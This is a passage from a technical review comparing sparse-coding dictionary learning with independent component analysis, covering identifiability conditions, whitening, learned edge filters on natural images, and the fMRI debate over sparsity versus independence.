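Now move each atom slightly, from aⱼ to aⱼ + t Σᵢ dᵢⱼaᵢ, where t is a small positive number and the dᵢⱼ describe the direction of the change. To keep the length of aⱼ equal to 1, the change must satisfy

dⱼⱼ = −Σ_{i≠j} mᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

to first order. The coefficients become uᵢ = sᵢ − t Σⱼ dᵢⱼsⱼ. If sᵢ is never exactly zero, its absolute value changes by −t sign(sᵢ) Σⱼ dᵢⱼsⱼ. For independent, symmetric sources, sign(sᵢ)sⱼ averages to zero whenever i and j differ, so only the terms with j = i contribute:

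change in J = −t Σⱼ dⱼⱼE|sⱼ| = t Σⱼ E|sⱼ| Σ_{i≠j} mᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

The numbers dᵢⱼ with i ≠ j are free. If atoms i and j have a nonzero inner product, giving dᵢⱼ the opposite sign lowers J. The true dictionary is therefore a stationary point only if all its atoms are orthogonal.

The objective falls when atoms at an acute angle spread apart, because this increases |det A|, and a dictionary with a larger determinant can produce the same data from smaller coefficients. In the ICA log-likelihood, the volume term, −log|det A|, exactly offsets this gain. With a unit-variance Laplace prior, the prior's contribution, −√2J, changes by t Σⱼ dⱼⱼ, and the volume term changes by −t Σⱼ dⱼⱼ.

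To find how far the minimum moves, take two unit-variance Laplace sources. The mean absolute value of a mixture Ps₁ + Qs₂ is

(1/√2)[|P| + Q²/(|P| + |Q|)]

If the true atoms have coherence 0.3, they are 72.5 degrees apart. At the nearest minimum of J, the atoms are 79.7 degrees apart and their coherence is 0.18. J is 1.401 there, compared with 1.414 at the true atoms. Moving from the true atoms to this minimum raises the ICA log-likelihood by 0.019 nats per sample because the coefficients are smaller, but lowers it by 0.031 because the volume is larger, so the likelihood is higher at the true atoms. For true coherences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, the coherences at the minimum are 0.06, 0.31 and 0.46 respectively. These values are for infinitely many samples, so more data would not remove the bias.

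Gribonval and Schnass (2009) note in *Dictionary Identification* that minimising absolute values corresponds to assuming Laplace sources, yet if the sources really are Laplace, the minimum can't lie exactly on the true dictionary, though it may be close. Orthogonal atoms are an exception in the limit of infinite data, where the two-source formula gives a local minimum at the true dictionary.

Olshausen and Field's rescaling has the same weakness. At the true dictionary, with very little noise, the average MAP update moves atom aⱼ in the direction of its filter wⱼ. Rescaling changes only the length of aⱼ, so it can cancel this movement only when wⱼ and aⱼ are parallel. Since wⱼ is perpendicular to every other atom, they can be parallel only if aⱼ is also perpendicular to every other atom.

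If an algorithm instead constrains each coefficient to have exactly unit variance, J doesn't change to first order at any coherence. The variance of uⱼ changes by −2t dⱼⱼE[sⱼ²], so the constraint forces dⱼⱼ = 0. This agrees with Hoyer's observation that his non-negative objective becomes a posterior probability in a noisy ICA model if the constraint applies to the coefficients instead of the atoms. But a variance constraint doesn't prevent copying. If one source is sparser than another, J can fall further when both outputs approach the sparser source, while two very large atoms nearly cancel in the reconstruction.

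### When exact zeros rescue the unit-norm objective

The calculation changes when sources are often exactly zero. When sᵢ = 0, any contamination from another source increases |uᵢ|, whichever way the atom moves. The objective then has a kink at the true dictionary, and this kink can outweigh the slope that pulls the atoms apart.

Suppose each of two independent sources is active with probability p and exactly zero otherwise, with the same symmetric distribution of active values. If μ is the inner product of the two atoms, then

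change in J = tE|s| · [μd₁₂ + (1 − p)|d₁₂| + μd₂₁ + (1 − p)|d₂₁|]

The expression is positive for every possible change exactly when the coherence μ satisfies |μ| < 1 − p. A coherence of 0.3 therefore meets the condition at p = 0.5, where the limit is 0.5, but not at p = 0.8, where the limit is 0.2. The condition does not depend on the distribution of the active values.

The failure at p = 0.8 is mild. With Gaussian active values, if one atom stays at its true direction, J is lowest when the other has turned so that the angle between them is about 3 degrees too large. The resulting dictionary has coherence 0.25 instead of 0.3. A researcher looking at the atoms might not notice the error, but the estimate still doesn't converge to the true dictionary.

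Gribonval and Schnass found this boundary by simulation. They drew sources with Gaussian active values, varied p and the coherence μ between two atoms, and repeated each setting a hundred times. For small p, learning errors were very rare when μ < 1 − p, as a rule of thumb. In one example with 1,000 data points, p = 0.7 and μ = 0.05, the objective had minima only at the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its atoms swapped.

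They also proved a sufficient condition for any number of atoms. In the limit of many samples, it requires that for every atom, the square root of the sum of its squared inner products with the other atoms is below 1 − p. For two atoms, this is the same condition as before. The number of samples needed grows roughly as n log n for n atoms, but the constants are large. For two atoms with coherence 0.3 and p = 0.5, their bound on the probability of failure drops below 1 only at about 460,000 samples.

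Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, replaced the sufficient condition with one that is also almost necessary. If the strict inequality is reversed, the true dictionary is not a local minimum. This confirms |μ| = 1 − p as the boundary for two atoms. The condition becomes stricter with more atoms because many small overlaps add up. The table gives limits, computed from the two papers' formulas, for ten atoms with the same positive inner product between every pair.

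| Probability that a source is active | Wu and Yu's boundary for the inner product | Largest value that Gribonval and Schnass's condition guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

So a coherence of 0.3 at p = 0.5 is safe for two atoms but not for ten that all overlap equally. Wu and Yu checked their boundary by simulating ten-atom dictionaries with batches of 2,000 data points. They started an alternating minimisation algorithm at the true dictionary and measured how far it drifted. The simulated boundary agreed well with the theoretical one. They also show that, for a given coherence μ, the objective tolerates an average of order 1/μ² active sources.

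Wu and Yu find that no dictionary, even an orthogonal one, is locally identifiable at p = 1. This result depends on their choice of Gaussian active values. At p = 1 the sources are Gaussian, and no method could separate them because their distribution is rotationally symmetric. Laplace sources are also never exactly zero, but they don't have this symmetry.

*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the unit-norm objective but another dictionary has a lower objective value. Choosing the best of several training runs by objective value could then select the wrong dictionary. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the true dictionary is the only *sharp* local minimum, meaning that the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from it. This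 suggests testing a learned dictionary by perturbing it slightly and checking whether the objective rises in this way. The test relies on exact zeros in the sources, so it would not identify the true dictionary when the sources are Laplace.

Their analysis also covers sources that are never negative, for which the two-atom condition is quite different. The average of sign(sᵢ)sⱼ is then no longer zero, and putting it into the perturbation calculation gives

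|μ − p| < 1 − p

or, equivalently, 2p − 1 < μ < 1. Positive coherence does no harm here, and orthogonal atoms fail once p exceeds 0.5. The rule "keep coherence below 1 − p" therefore belongs to symmetric sources.

### Keeping the volume in dictionary learning

Some dictionary-learning methods keep the determinant. Hu and Huang proposed choosing the dictionary with the smallest |det A| among those that reproduce the data exactly while keeping the mean absolute value of every coefficient below a fixed limit. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) restates this method, extends it to systems that change over time, and shows that the extended method is the maximum-likelihood estimator for Laplace inputs.

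For ordinary data vectors the link to ICA takes one step. The ICA log-likelihood with a Laplace prior of scale b is, up to a constant,

−log|det A| − Σⱼ E|uⱼ|/b

For any choice of atom directions, the lengths that maximise the likelihood make E|uⱼ| = b for every source. With these lengths, the second term equals −n for every dictionary, so maximising the likelihood means minimising |det A|. Hu and Huang's method is ICA with a Laplace prior, although it comes from the dictionary-learning literature.

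The theorem guarantees that every global minimum is the true dictionary, up to order, sign and scale, if the sources are spread out enough. If s is the vector of sources, each scaled to have a mean absolute value of 1, the mean of |v·s| must be at least ‖v‖ for every weight vector v, with equality only when v has a single nonzero entry.

For an equal mixture of two sources, the mean of |v·s| divided by ‖v‖ is 1.06 if they are Laplace, exactly 1 if they are Gaussian and 0.94 if they are uniform. The condition therefore rules out Gaussian and uniform sources. It contains no limit on coherence, because it concerns only the sources. Two sources with Gaussian active values and p = 0.8 satisfy it in the limit of infinite data, since

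(1 − p)(|v₁| + |v₂|) + p‖v‖ > ‖v‖

whenever both weights are nonzero. The volume objective thus recovers atoms with coherence 0.3 in a case where the unit-norm objective does not. The problem is still nonconvex, however, so an algorithm may stop before it reaches the global minimum.

### Whitening restores the agreement

Making the volume constant is another way to deal with it. For noiseless data with uncorrelated sources of unit variance, whitening makes the true dictionary orthogonal. In the example with coherence 0.3, the data have variance 1.3 along the line midway between the atoms and 0.7 perpendicular to it. Dividing the two coordinates by √1.3 and √0.7 moves the atoms from 72.5 degrees apart to exactly 90 and leaves them at unit length.

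If one then searches only among orthogonal dictionaries, |det A| is always 1, the filters are the atoms themselves, and the noiseless objective for whitened data z is

Σⱼ E|aⱼ·z|

This is the objective of ICA with a Laplace prior on whitened data, up to a constant factor. The missing log-determinant no longer matters because it is zero for every candidate dictionary.

The agreement even survives a positive penalty weight. As Mairal and colleagues show, the coefficients for an orthogonal dictionary come from moving each inner product towards zero by λ. Substituting these coefficients back into the sparse-coding objective leaves Σⱼ E[h(aⱼ·z)], with

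h(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ λ, and λ|u| − λ²/2 otherwise

At λ = 1, h is the Huber function that Ablin and colleagues used in infomax as a fast substitute for log cosh. Orthogonal dictionary learning with an absolute-value penalty is therefore ICA with a Huber prior, even though dictionary learning sets many coefficients to zero and ICA sets none.

For unit-variance Laplace sources, the true dictionary is a local optimum for every λ > 0, although a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. The stability condition from the previous section, with h in place of log cosh, is E[h″(s) − s h′(s)] > 0. For these sources the left side equals λexp(−√2λ)/√2, which is positive for every λ > 0.

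Whitening forces the estimated sources to be exactly uncorrelated in a finite sample, while unconstrained maximum likelihood allows small chance correlations. Orthogonal dictionary learning therefore matches ICA at any sample size if ICA also requires uncorrelated sources, but it matches unconstrained ICA only in the limit of infinite data.

Noise weakens the argument because whitening then uses the combined covariance of signal and noise. Adding noise of variance 0.1 to each coordinate in the same example leaves the whitened atoms with a coherence of 0.03, so an orthogonal dictionary can only approximate them.

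The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be orthogonal. The dictionary also has no inverse, so researchers have to approximate the integral that gives the marginal likelihood. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, note that a sparse code uses only the atoms it needs for a given input, which makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the data. An ICA filter matrix is linear, so it can't reproduce that function.

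The table lists the conditions under which the two methods give the same dictionary.

| Condition | Why it matters | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Square, invertible dictionary | The likelihood has a closed form containing log\|det W\| | No filter matrix inverts the dictionary, and the likelihood stays an integral |
| No noise | The integral shrinks to the single point s = Wx | ICA filters pass noise into the sources, and whitened atoms are no longer exactly orthogonal |
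| Same prior | Both objectives penalise the same function of the sources | Finite-sample estimates differ, and a prior of the wrong type can make one method fail |
| Volume term, or whitening with orthogonal atoms | Atoms gain nothing by growing or spreading apart | Without a scale constraint, atoms grow without limit; with unit-length atoms, overlapping ones drift apart unless exact zeros are frequent enough |

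## Did the two methods find the same features in natural images?

Sparse coding and ICA both learned small, oriented edge patterns from photographs of nature. The patterns look much alike once both methods receive images preprocessed the same way. They also resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges or bars at a particular place and angle. But many other learning rules produce similar patterns from such images, so the similarity between the sparse coding and ICA patterns is only weak evidence that the two objectives are equivalent.

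### The two experiments

| | Sparse coding (1996) | ICA (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ten landscapes from the American northwest, 512 × 512 pixels each | four scenes with trees and leaves |
| Patches | 16 × 16 pixels, about 400,000 presentations | 12 × 12 pixels, 17,595 patches |
| Preprocessing | approximate whitening combined with a low-pass filter | exact whitening of the patches |
| Sparsity function or nonlinearity | log(1 + s²) | logistic function |
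| Learned | 192 atoms | 144 filters |

Olshausen and Field started from random atoms and updated them about 4,000 times, once every 100 patches. The final reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Most atoms occupied only part of the patch, had a clear orientation and covered a limited range of spatial frequencies, which varied from coarse to fine across atoms. This range averaged 1.1 octaves (doublings of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The atoms' length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells.

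The dictionary of 192 atoms was arguably overcomplete, even though a 16 × 16 patch has 256 pixels. The low-pass filter strongly weakens frequencies above 200 cycles per picture, and only about 48% of the frequencies in a 512 × 512 image lie below that limit. Nearly all the variance left after filtering is therefore in roughly 123 dimensions of a patch, which is fewer than the number of atoms.

Whether the algorithm produces edges depends on the data. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from sparse pixels, sparse gratings and overlapping Gabor functions, which are wave patterns that fade out from a centre. In each case the learned atoms matched the components of the images.

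Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used the natural-gradient form of infomax and made 30 passes through their image patches. *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports 106 oriented filters, 37 small checkerboard patterns and one filter for the average brightness of the patch. Random starting weights and unwhitened data gave similar results, though training took much longer.

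### Filters and atoms

Olshausen and Field's atoms range from coarse to fine, while most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters are very fine. This doesn't show that the methods found different features, because it compares the atoms of one with the filters of the other. An atom and a filter can look quite different even when they belong to the same source.

The relation between them follows from decorrelation. If the outputs u = Wx are uncorrelated and have unit variance, then WCWᵀ = I, where C is the covariance matrix of the data. Multiplying by W⁻¹ = A on the left gives

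A = CWᵀ, or aᵢ = Cwᵢ for each source

Each atom is therefore its filter multiplied by the covariance matrix. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so this multiplication blurs the filter.

Take two neighbouring pixels with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. One possible pair of filters and atoms is:

| Source | Filter | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| 2 | (−2.06, 2.29) | (0, 0.44) |

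The filter for source 1 uses only one pixel, but its atom brightens both pixels almost equally. For source 2, the filter takes a difference between the pixels, and the atom changes only one of them. Someone who compared filters from one method with atoms from the other would conclude that the methods had found different sources, even if the sources were the same. With whitened data, C is the identity matrix, so each filter is the same as its atom.

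Bell and Sejnowski's results show this effect. On the original images, their filters are localised, but the atoms look like edges that extend across the patch. On the whitened images, the filters and atoms look the same. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the atoms became localised, covered several scales, and looked similar to the 144 atoms that Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, had learned from 12 × 12 patches. Preprocessing therefore explains part of the original difference.

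This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, and it fits the earlier derivation, in which whitening brings their objectives together. But Bell and Sejnowski judged the similarity by eye, without pairing up individual atoms or reporting a similarity score, so the experiment shows that the methods find the same kind of feature but not that they learn the same dictionary.

Sparse coding also has no fixed filter to compare with an ICA filter, so Olshausen and Field measured how each coefficient responded to single spots of light at every position. The resulting receptive fields had the same general shape as the atoms but were somewhat smaller, because the sparsity penalty makes each coefficient more selective.

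The checkerboard filters point to another difference. An ICA matrix must be invertible, so it needs filters for every direction of the data, including very fine detail with little variance. Sparse coding can leave such detail in the reconstruction error.

### Sparseness of the outputs

Bell and Sejnowski used the same images to compare ICA with two other ways of choosing the rotation that whitening does not determine. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives orthogonal filters that spread over the whole patch like waves. Symmetric whitening, which they call ZCA, gives filters each centred on a single pixel.

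The ICA outputs were sparser, with an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 for ZCA and 3.74 for PCA. Pairs of ICA outputs were also less dependent, since their joint distribution was closer to the product of their separate distributions. But the PCA and ZCA outputs were still strongly super-Gaussian, although neither method optimizes for sparseness.

Olshausen and Field report a kurtosis of 20 for their coefficients, but part of this comes from their inference step, which pushes small coefficients towards zero and so raises kurtosis whatever the atoms are. Even the random atoms at the start of training gave a value of 7.0. The kurtosis of 20 therefore doesn't show that sparse coding found sparser features than ICA. The rise from 7.0 to 20 is a fairer measure of learning, along with the fall in the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits.

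### Comparison with simple cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, tested the resemblance to neurons more thoroughly. They ran the FastICA algorithm on the logarithm of light intensity in patches of 18 × 18 pixels, in batches of 120,000, from 4,212 calibrated photographs. They then compared the distribution of filter properties with published measurements from macaques. They used filters rather than atoms because a filter, like a receptive field, describes what a unit responds to, whereas an atom describes what the unit adds to the image.

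Four distributions matched the measurements reasonably well: the range of spatial frequencies, the range of orientations, the length of the receptive field and the ratio of length to width. None differed significantly (p > 0.18 in every case). The test was fairly lenient, though, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf based the error bars for ICA on the large variation between sets of images. They also rescaled the filter lengths to fit the neurons, so only the shape of the length distribution counts as evidence.

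The ICA filters didn't match simple cells in preferred spatial frequency. Simple cells cover a wide range of scales, while nearly all the filters were close to the finest scale that the pixel grid allows. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf note that Olshausen and Field's sparse coding atoms include somewhat more coarse patterns, but still far fewer than the cortex does.

Some features of the filters came from the pixel grid. Horizontal and vertical filters remained too common even after the researchers rotated each patch at random, which removes any preferred direction from the images. When they kept all 324 dimensions of the patches, about 30% of the filters had no orientation, similar to the share of checkerboards in Bell and Sejnowski's results. When they kept only the 240 dimensions with the most variance, all the filters were oriented.

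The filters also depended on the choice of photographs. A set dominated by waterside grass and reeds gave noticeably different filters from a set taken inside a wood. This suggests that a large image collection contains more components than a single patch has dimensions, which is a reason to consider overcomplete codes.

Later measurements made the match with neurons look weaker. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) found that Gabor functions describe macaque receptive fields well. But according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, he also observed important differences between those fields and ICA components.

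### How much does ICA improve the code?

The aim of ICA is to make its outputs as independent as possible. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much dependence its edge filters remove beyond what whitening removes, using about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, in colour and in grey. Their baseline was whitening followed by a random rotation, which gives filters with no regular structure beyond a limited frequency range.

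They measured dependence by multi-information, the sum of the entropies of the separate outputs minus their joint entropy. It is zero only when the outputs are independent. All the transformations had the same determinant and therefore the same joint entropy, so they had to estimate only the separate entropies.

| Reduction in multi-information, bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, relative to raw pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
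| Further reduction with symmetric whitening | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Further reduction with PCA | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Further reduction with ICA | 0.135 | 0.077 |

ICA's advantage over random whitening makes up only 3.2% of its total reduction for colour images and 2.4% for grey ones. PCA, which produces no localised edge filters, achieves almost half of that advantage. For larger patches, ICA's advantage stayed at about 3% of its total reduction.

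Earlier estimates had been much higher. Lewicki and Olshausen reported an improvement of 15–20% over traditional codes, and another group found more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues argue that Lewicki and Olshausen's figure is inconclusive because a filter had already removed much of the ordinary correlation from their images. They couldn't reproduce the other group's result even with the same colour images, and couldn't identify the cause because the estimation procedure was unclear.

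The data strongly favour the ICA edge filters over a random rotation, even though the coding gain is small and most of the saving comes from whitening. On new grey patches, the ICA model needed 0.088 fewer bits per component than the random rotation, or about 4 bits per patch. Over 40,000 patches, this adds up to a log-likelihood difference of roughly 170,000 bits.

The more serious problem is that the outputs aren't independent. Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a spherically symmetric model, in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its length as a vector. This model gives every rotation the same likelihood, so it provides no reason to prefer edge filters to any others. It has two parameters, compared with 10,440 for the ICA model of colour patches, yet it fitted the images better.

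| Average coding cost, bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| ICA | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherically symmetric model | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed that the ICA outputs were dependent by shuffling each one separately across the patches. This kept each output's distribution but removed its dependence on the others. When they then mixed the shuffled outputs with a random rotation, the results were almost exactly Gaussian, as expected for sums of many independent variables. The same rotation of the real patches gave distributions close to Laplace. Shuffling would not have made this difference if the ICA outputs had been independent.

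The "independent components" of natural images are only the least dependent outputs that a linear transformation can produce. Sparse coding has the same problem because its penalty also assumes independence. Eichhorn and colleagues expected sparse coding's noise term to improve the fit, but nobody had compared sparse coding with ICA on this measure.

ICA did worse than PCA at reconstructing pixels from rounded coefficients. For the same squared error, ICA with atoms of equal length needed up to 1 bit more per component than PCA. PCA atoms are orthogonal, so rounding errors in different coefficients don't reinforce one another. ICA makes its outputs less dependent by using atoms that aren't orthogonal on unwhitened images.

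### Other objectives that produce edges

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why so many methods learn similar features. They consider a single unit that changes its weights by the rule

Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

while the length of w stays fixed. This rule climbs the average of F(w·x), where f is the derivative of F. For ICA, f comes from the score of the assumed source density. For sparse coding with one unit, it comes from the function that turns the input w·x into a coefficient.

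They tried ten choices of f on whitened natural images. Seven produced localised, oriented filters, including functions taken from ICA and from three versions of sparse coding. Reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. The other three functions were a linear one, which can't distinguish directions in white data, and two symmetric ones.

If F has a higher average for a Laplace variable than for a Gaussian one, the rule favours outputs with heavy tails, which edge filters produce on natural images. About half of all functions meet this condition. As in extended infomax, the sign of one expectation matters more than the exact form of the prior, and the images determine most of the filter's shape.

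This analysis doesn't show that the full methods are identical, because it considers only a single unit. Sparse coding differs from a linear filter because each atom's coefficient depends on which other atoms represent the same part of the image, and with a single unit there are no other atoms.

A model can learn similar features even without assuming that features add up. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, compared a standard linear model with an otherwise identical one in which image components can hide one another, as objects do in real scenes. Both learned many Gabor-like features, but the model with occlusion encoded the images much more sparsely. Similar edge detectors can therefore come from models that make different assumptions about how images arise and infer different active features for a given patch.

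## Are the sparsest components also the most independent ones?

On natural images, ICA's edge filters produced outputs that were both sparser and less dependent than those of other whitening filters. But the sparsest components aren't always the most independent. For whitened data, a sparsity penalty measures the dependence between the outputs plus their mismatch with a sparse prior, and the mismatch can determine which axes minimize the penalty.

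### Mutual information and the L1 penalty

The mutual information of the outputs u₁, …, uₙ is the quantity that Eichhorn and colleagues measured as multi-information:

I(u) = Σᵢ H(uᵢ) − H(u)

Let z be whitened data and u = Wz with W orthogonal. Since |det W| = 1, the joint entropy H(u) equals H(z) for every W, so minimising the mutual information between the components of u means minimising the sum of their individual entropies.

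A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all densities with a given variance, so a unit-variance density with low entropy is far from Gaussian. Cardoso points out that sparsity is just one way of being non-Gaussian.

The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. Let q be the unit-variance Laplace density, so that −log q(u) = √2|u| + ½ log 2. The average of this expression is the cross-entropy between the output and the prior, which always equals the output's entropy plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from q. Summing over the outputs gives

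√2 Σᵢ E|uᵢ| + (n/2) log 2 = I(u) + H(z) + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q)

where pᵢ is the actual density of output i. Up to constants, the L1 objective is the mutual information plus a mismatch term. The table applies this to two unit-variance sources, in nats.

| Sources | Rotation from the true axes | Mutual information | Mismatch with the Laplace prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
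| Laplace | 45° | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Uniform | 0° | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Uniform | 45° | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

For Laplace sources, dependence and mismatch with the Laplace prior are both lowest on the true axes. Rotating uniform sources adds 0.31 nats of dependence but removes 0.45 nats of mismatch, so the Laplace prior fits better on the wrong axes. *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, by Bénichou and Saito, uses uniform sources as its first example of sparsity and independence selecting different axes.

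If the data really are a mixture of independent sources, the mutual information reaches its minimum of zero at the true sources, whatever their densities. The L1 objective has its global minimum there if every source is Laplace. For other densities, a small rotation gives a local test like the one for log cosh. The true axes are a local minimum if, for every pair of sources, the sum of

2p(0) − E|s|

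is positive, where p(0) is the density of the centred, unit-variance source at zero. The expression is +0.71 for a Laplace source, 0 for a Gaussian and −0.29 for a uniform one. A source that is exactly zero with positive probability always passes, because its density at zero is infinite.

### Two points and a spike

Suppose x is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. On the original axes, exactly one coordinate is nonzero, and the L1 norm is always 1. But each coordinate determines the other. Each has an entropy of one bit, as does the pair, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

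After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is always 0.707, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is 0.707 or −0.707. Because the first coordinate is constant, the two are independent and their mutual information is zero. But the L1 norm has risen to 1.414, so the sparsest axes in this example are not the most independent ones.

This example depends on where zero lies. ICA normally subtracts the mean first, which turns the two points into (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Each point then has an L1 norm of 1 on the original axes and 0.707 on the rotated ones, so the rotated components are both sparser and more independent. The centred points also lie on a line, so no linear transformation can give them unit variance in every direction.

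Adding random signs gives a counterexample that still holds after centring. Let x be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, like the dependent pair in the first section. The mean is zero, and the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. On the original axes, the L1 norm is 1 and the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates take all four combinations of ±0.707 with equal probability, so they are independent, and the L1 norm is 1.414. Each independent source takes only two values and has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, so a sparse prior fits it badly.

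Bénichou and Saito extended the two-point example to n dimensions. Their spike process puts a single 1 at a random position in a vector of zeros. On the original axes, the mutual information is (n − 1)log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits, which is 1 for n = 2 and 1.29 for n = 5, and approaches 1.44 as n grows. They proved several results about it:

- The original axes are the sparsest orthonormal basis for every n.
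- For n ≥ 5, no orthonormal basis has less dependence than the original axes. In four dimensions, a basis of square waves does better, with 1 bit instead of 1.25.
- For n > 2, no invertible linear transformation makes the coordinates independent. Without the restriction to orthonormal bases, the lowest mutual information at n = 5 is 0.57 bits, because one coordinate can hold the sum of the entries, which never varies.

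For n ≥ 5, a second orthonormal basis ties with the original axes for least dependence, even though every spike has only nonzero coordinates in the second basis. At n = 5, the L1 norm of a spike's coordinates is 2.2 in the second basis and 1 in the original. Bénichou and Saito conclude that low dependence doesn't imply sparsity. But the entries of a spike vector sum to 1, so changing to the second basis subtracts 2/n from every coordinate. The two sets of coordinates are therefore identical after centring, which makes the tie weak evidence of a conflict between sparsity and independence.

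In *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence*, Saito drew the spike's height from a normal distribution. The resulting process has zero mean and equal variance in every direction. He proved that the original axes are the orthonormal basis with the greatest sparsity and the highest total kurtosis, but could only conjecture that they are also the least dependent.

With mutual information as the measure, a short argument proves the conjecture. In any other orthonormal basis, some spike has at least two nonzero coordinates in a fixed ratio, so one determines the other. If the heights are continuous, this makes the mutual information infinite, while on the original axes it has the same finite value as before. In two dimensions, random heights therefore give the opposite result from the four-point example, even though exactly one coordinate is active in both.

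### The dispute over brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often use ICA to split the recordings into maps of activity, each with its own time course. Each voxel is a data point, so ICA looks for maps that are independent across voxels.

In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues argued that infomax and FastICA succeed on fMRI data because the maps are sparse. They simulated two maps of 100 × 100 voxels, each with an active rectangle on an inactive background. Voxel values followed logistic distributions, with a mean of 2 in the rectangle and −1 in the background. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the voxels, so the maps were independent when the rectangles overlapped in 15% × 20% = 3% of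 the voxels.

Both algorithms separated the independent maps when active and background values had the same spread, but failed when the active values had half that spread. They succeeded again once the rectangles no longer overlapped, although this made the maps dependent. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned the source densities, separated the independent maps but did less well on the non-overlapping ones.

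Daubechies and colleagues then varied the overlap and the size of the rectangles, running 99 simulations per setting. With rectangles covering 4% and 5% of the voxels, FastICA and infomax both worked at every overlap. With larger rectangles, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, while infomax worked only when the rectangles hardly overlapped.

They also scanned three people watching two flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disc. In one condition, the overlap made the two stimuli independent within the disc. This independence gave little or no advantage when the analysis included only voxels that responded to the disc. In most conditions, the results improved as the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the area analyzed.

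Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that Daubechies and colleagues had misidentified the sources when they matched infomax's squashing function to the active values alone. An ICA source is the whole map, including the background. For the larger rectangles, the density of the whole map has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, which suits neither algorithm.

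Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with sources that were always independent, using 100 sets of sources with random mixing matrices. They added a case with very large rectangles, chosen to maximise the kurtosis, and two more algorithms: infomax with a sub-Gaussian prior and a flexible method called ICA-EBM. The table gives the separation error, which runs from 0 to 1, with values below 0.1 indicating good separation. The third column gives the result of applying the L1 test above to the published densities, summed over the two sources.

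| Active share of the map | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Sum of 2p(0) − E\|s\| | Infomax, sparse prior | FastICA | Infomax, sub-Gaussian prior | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.88 and 0.81 | +0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26 and 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00 and 0.08 | −0.67 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| about 95% | 5.64 and 5.64 | +0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

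Infomax with a sparse prior succeeds when the sum is positive and fails when it is negative. Calhoun and colleagues are therefore right that its failures on independent maps come from the mismatch term, and that a method that adapts to the source densities avoids them.

Calhoun and colleagues' last case is less convincing as evidence against sparsity. They count it as the least sparse because nearly every voxel is active, yet infomax does best on it. But after centring, the active voxels lie close to zero and the few background voxels lie far from it, so the map is sparse, with its large values in the background. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on the choice of zero.

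The two sides also disagreed about an example in which each data point lies mostly along one of two directions, with a Gaussian amplitude. Both algorithms found the directions. Daubechies and colleagues credited sparsity for this, reasoning that ICA can't separate Gaussian sources. Calhoun and colleagues showed that the sources aren't Gaussian. Each source's distribution is a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a narrow one, and the two sources have excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5. As Daubechies and colleagues said, the sources are dependent, because a large value of one goes with a small value of the other, but ICA still recovered them.

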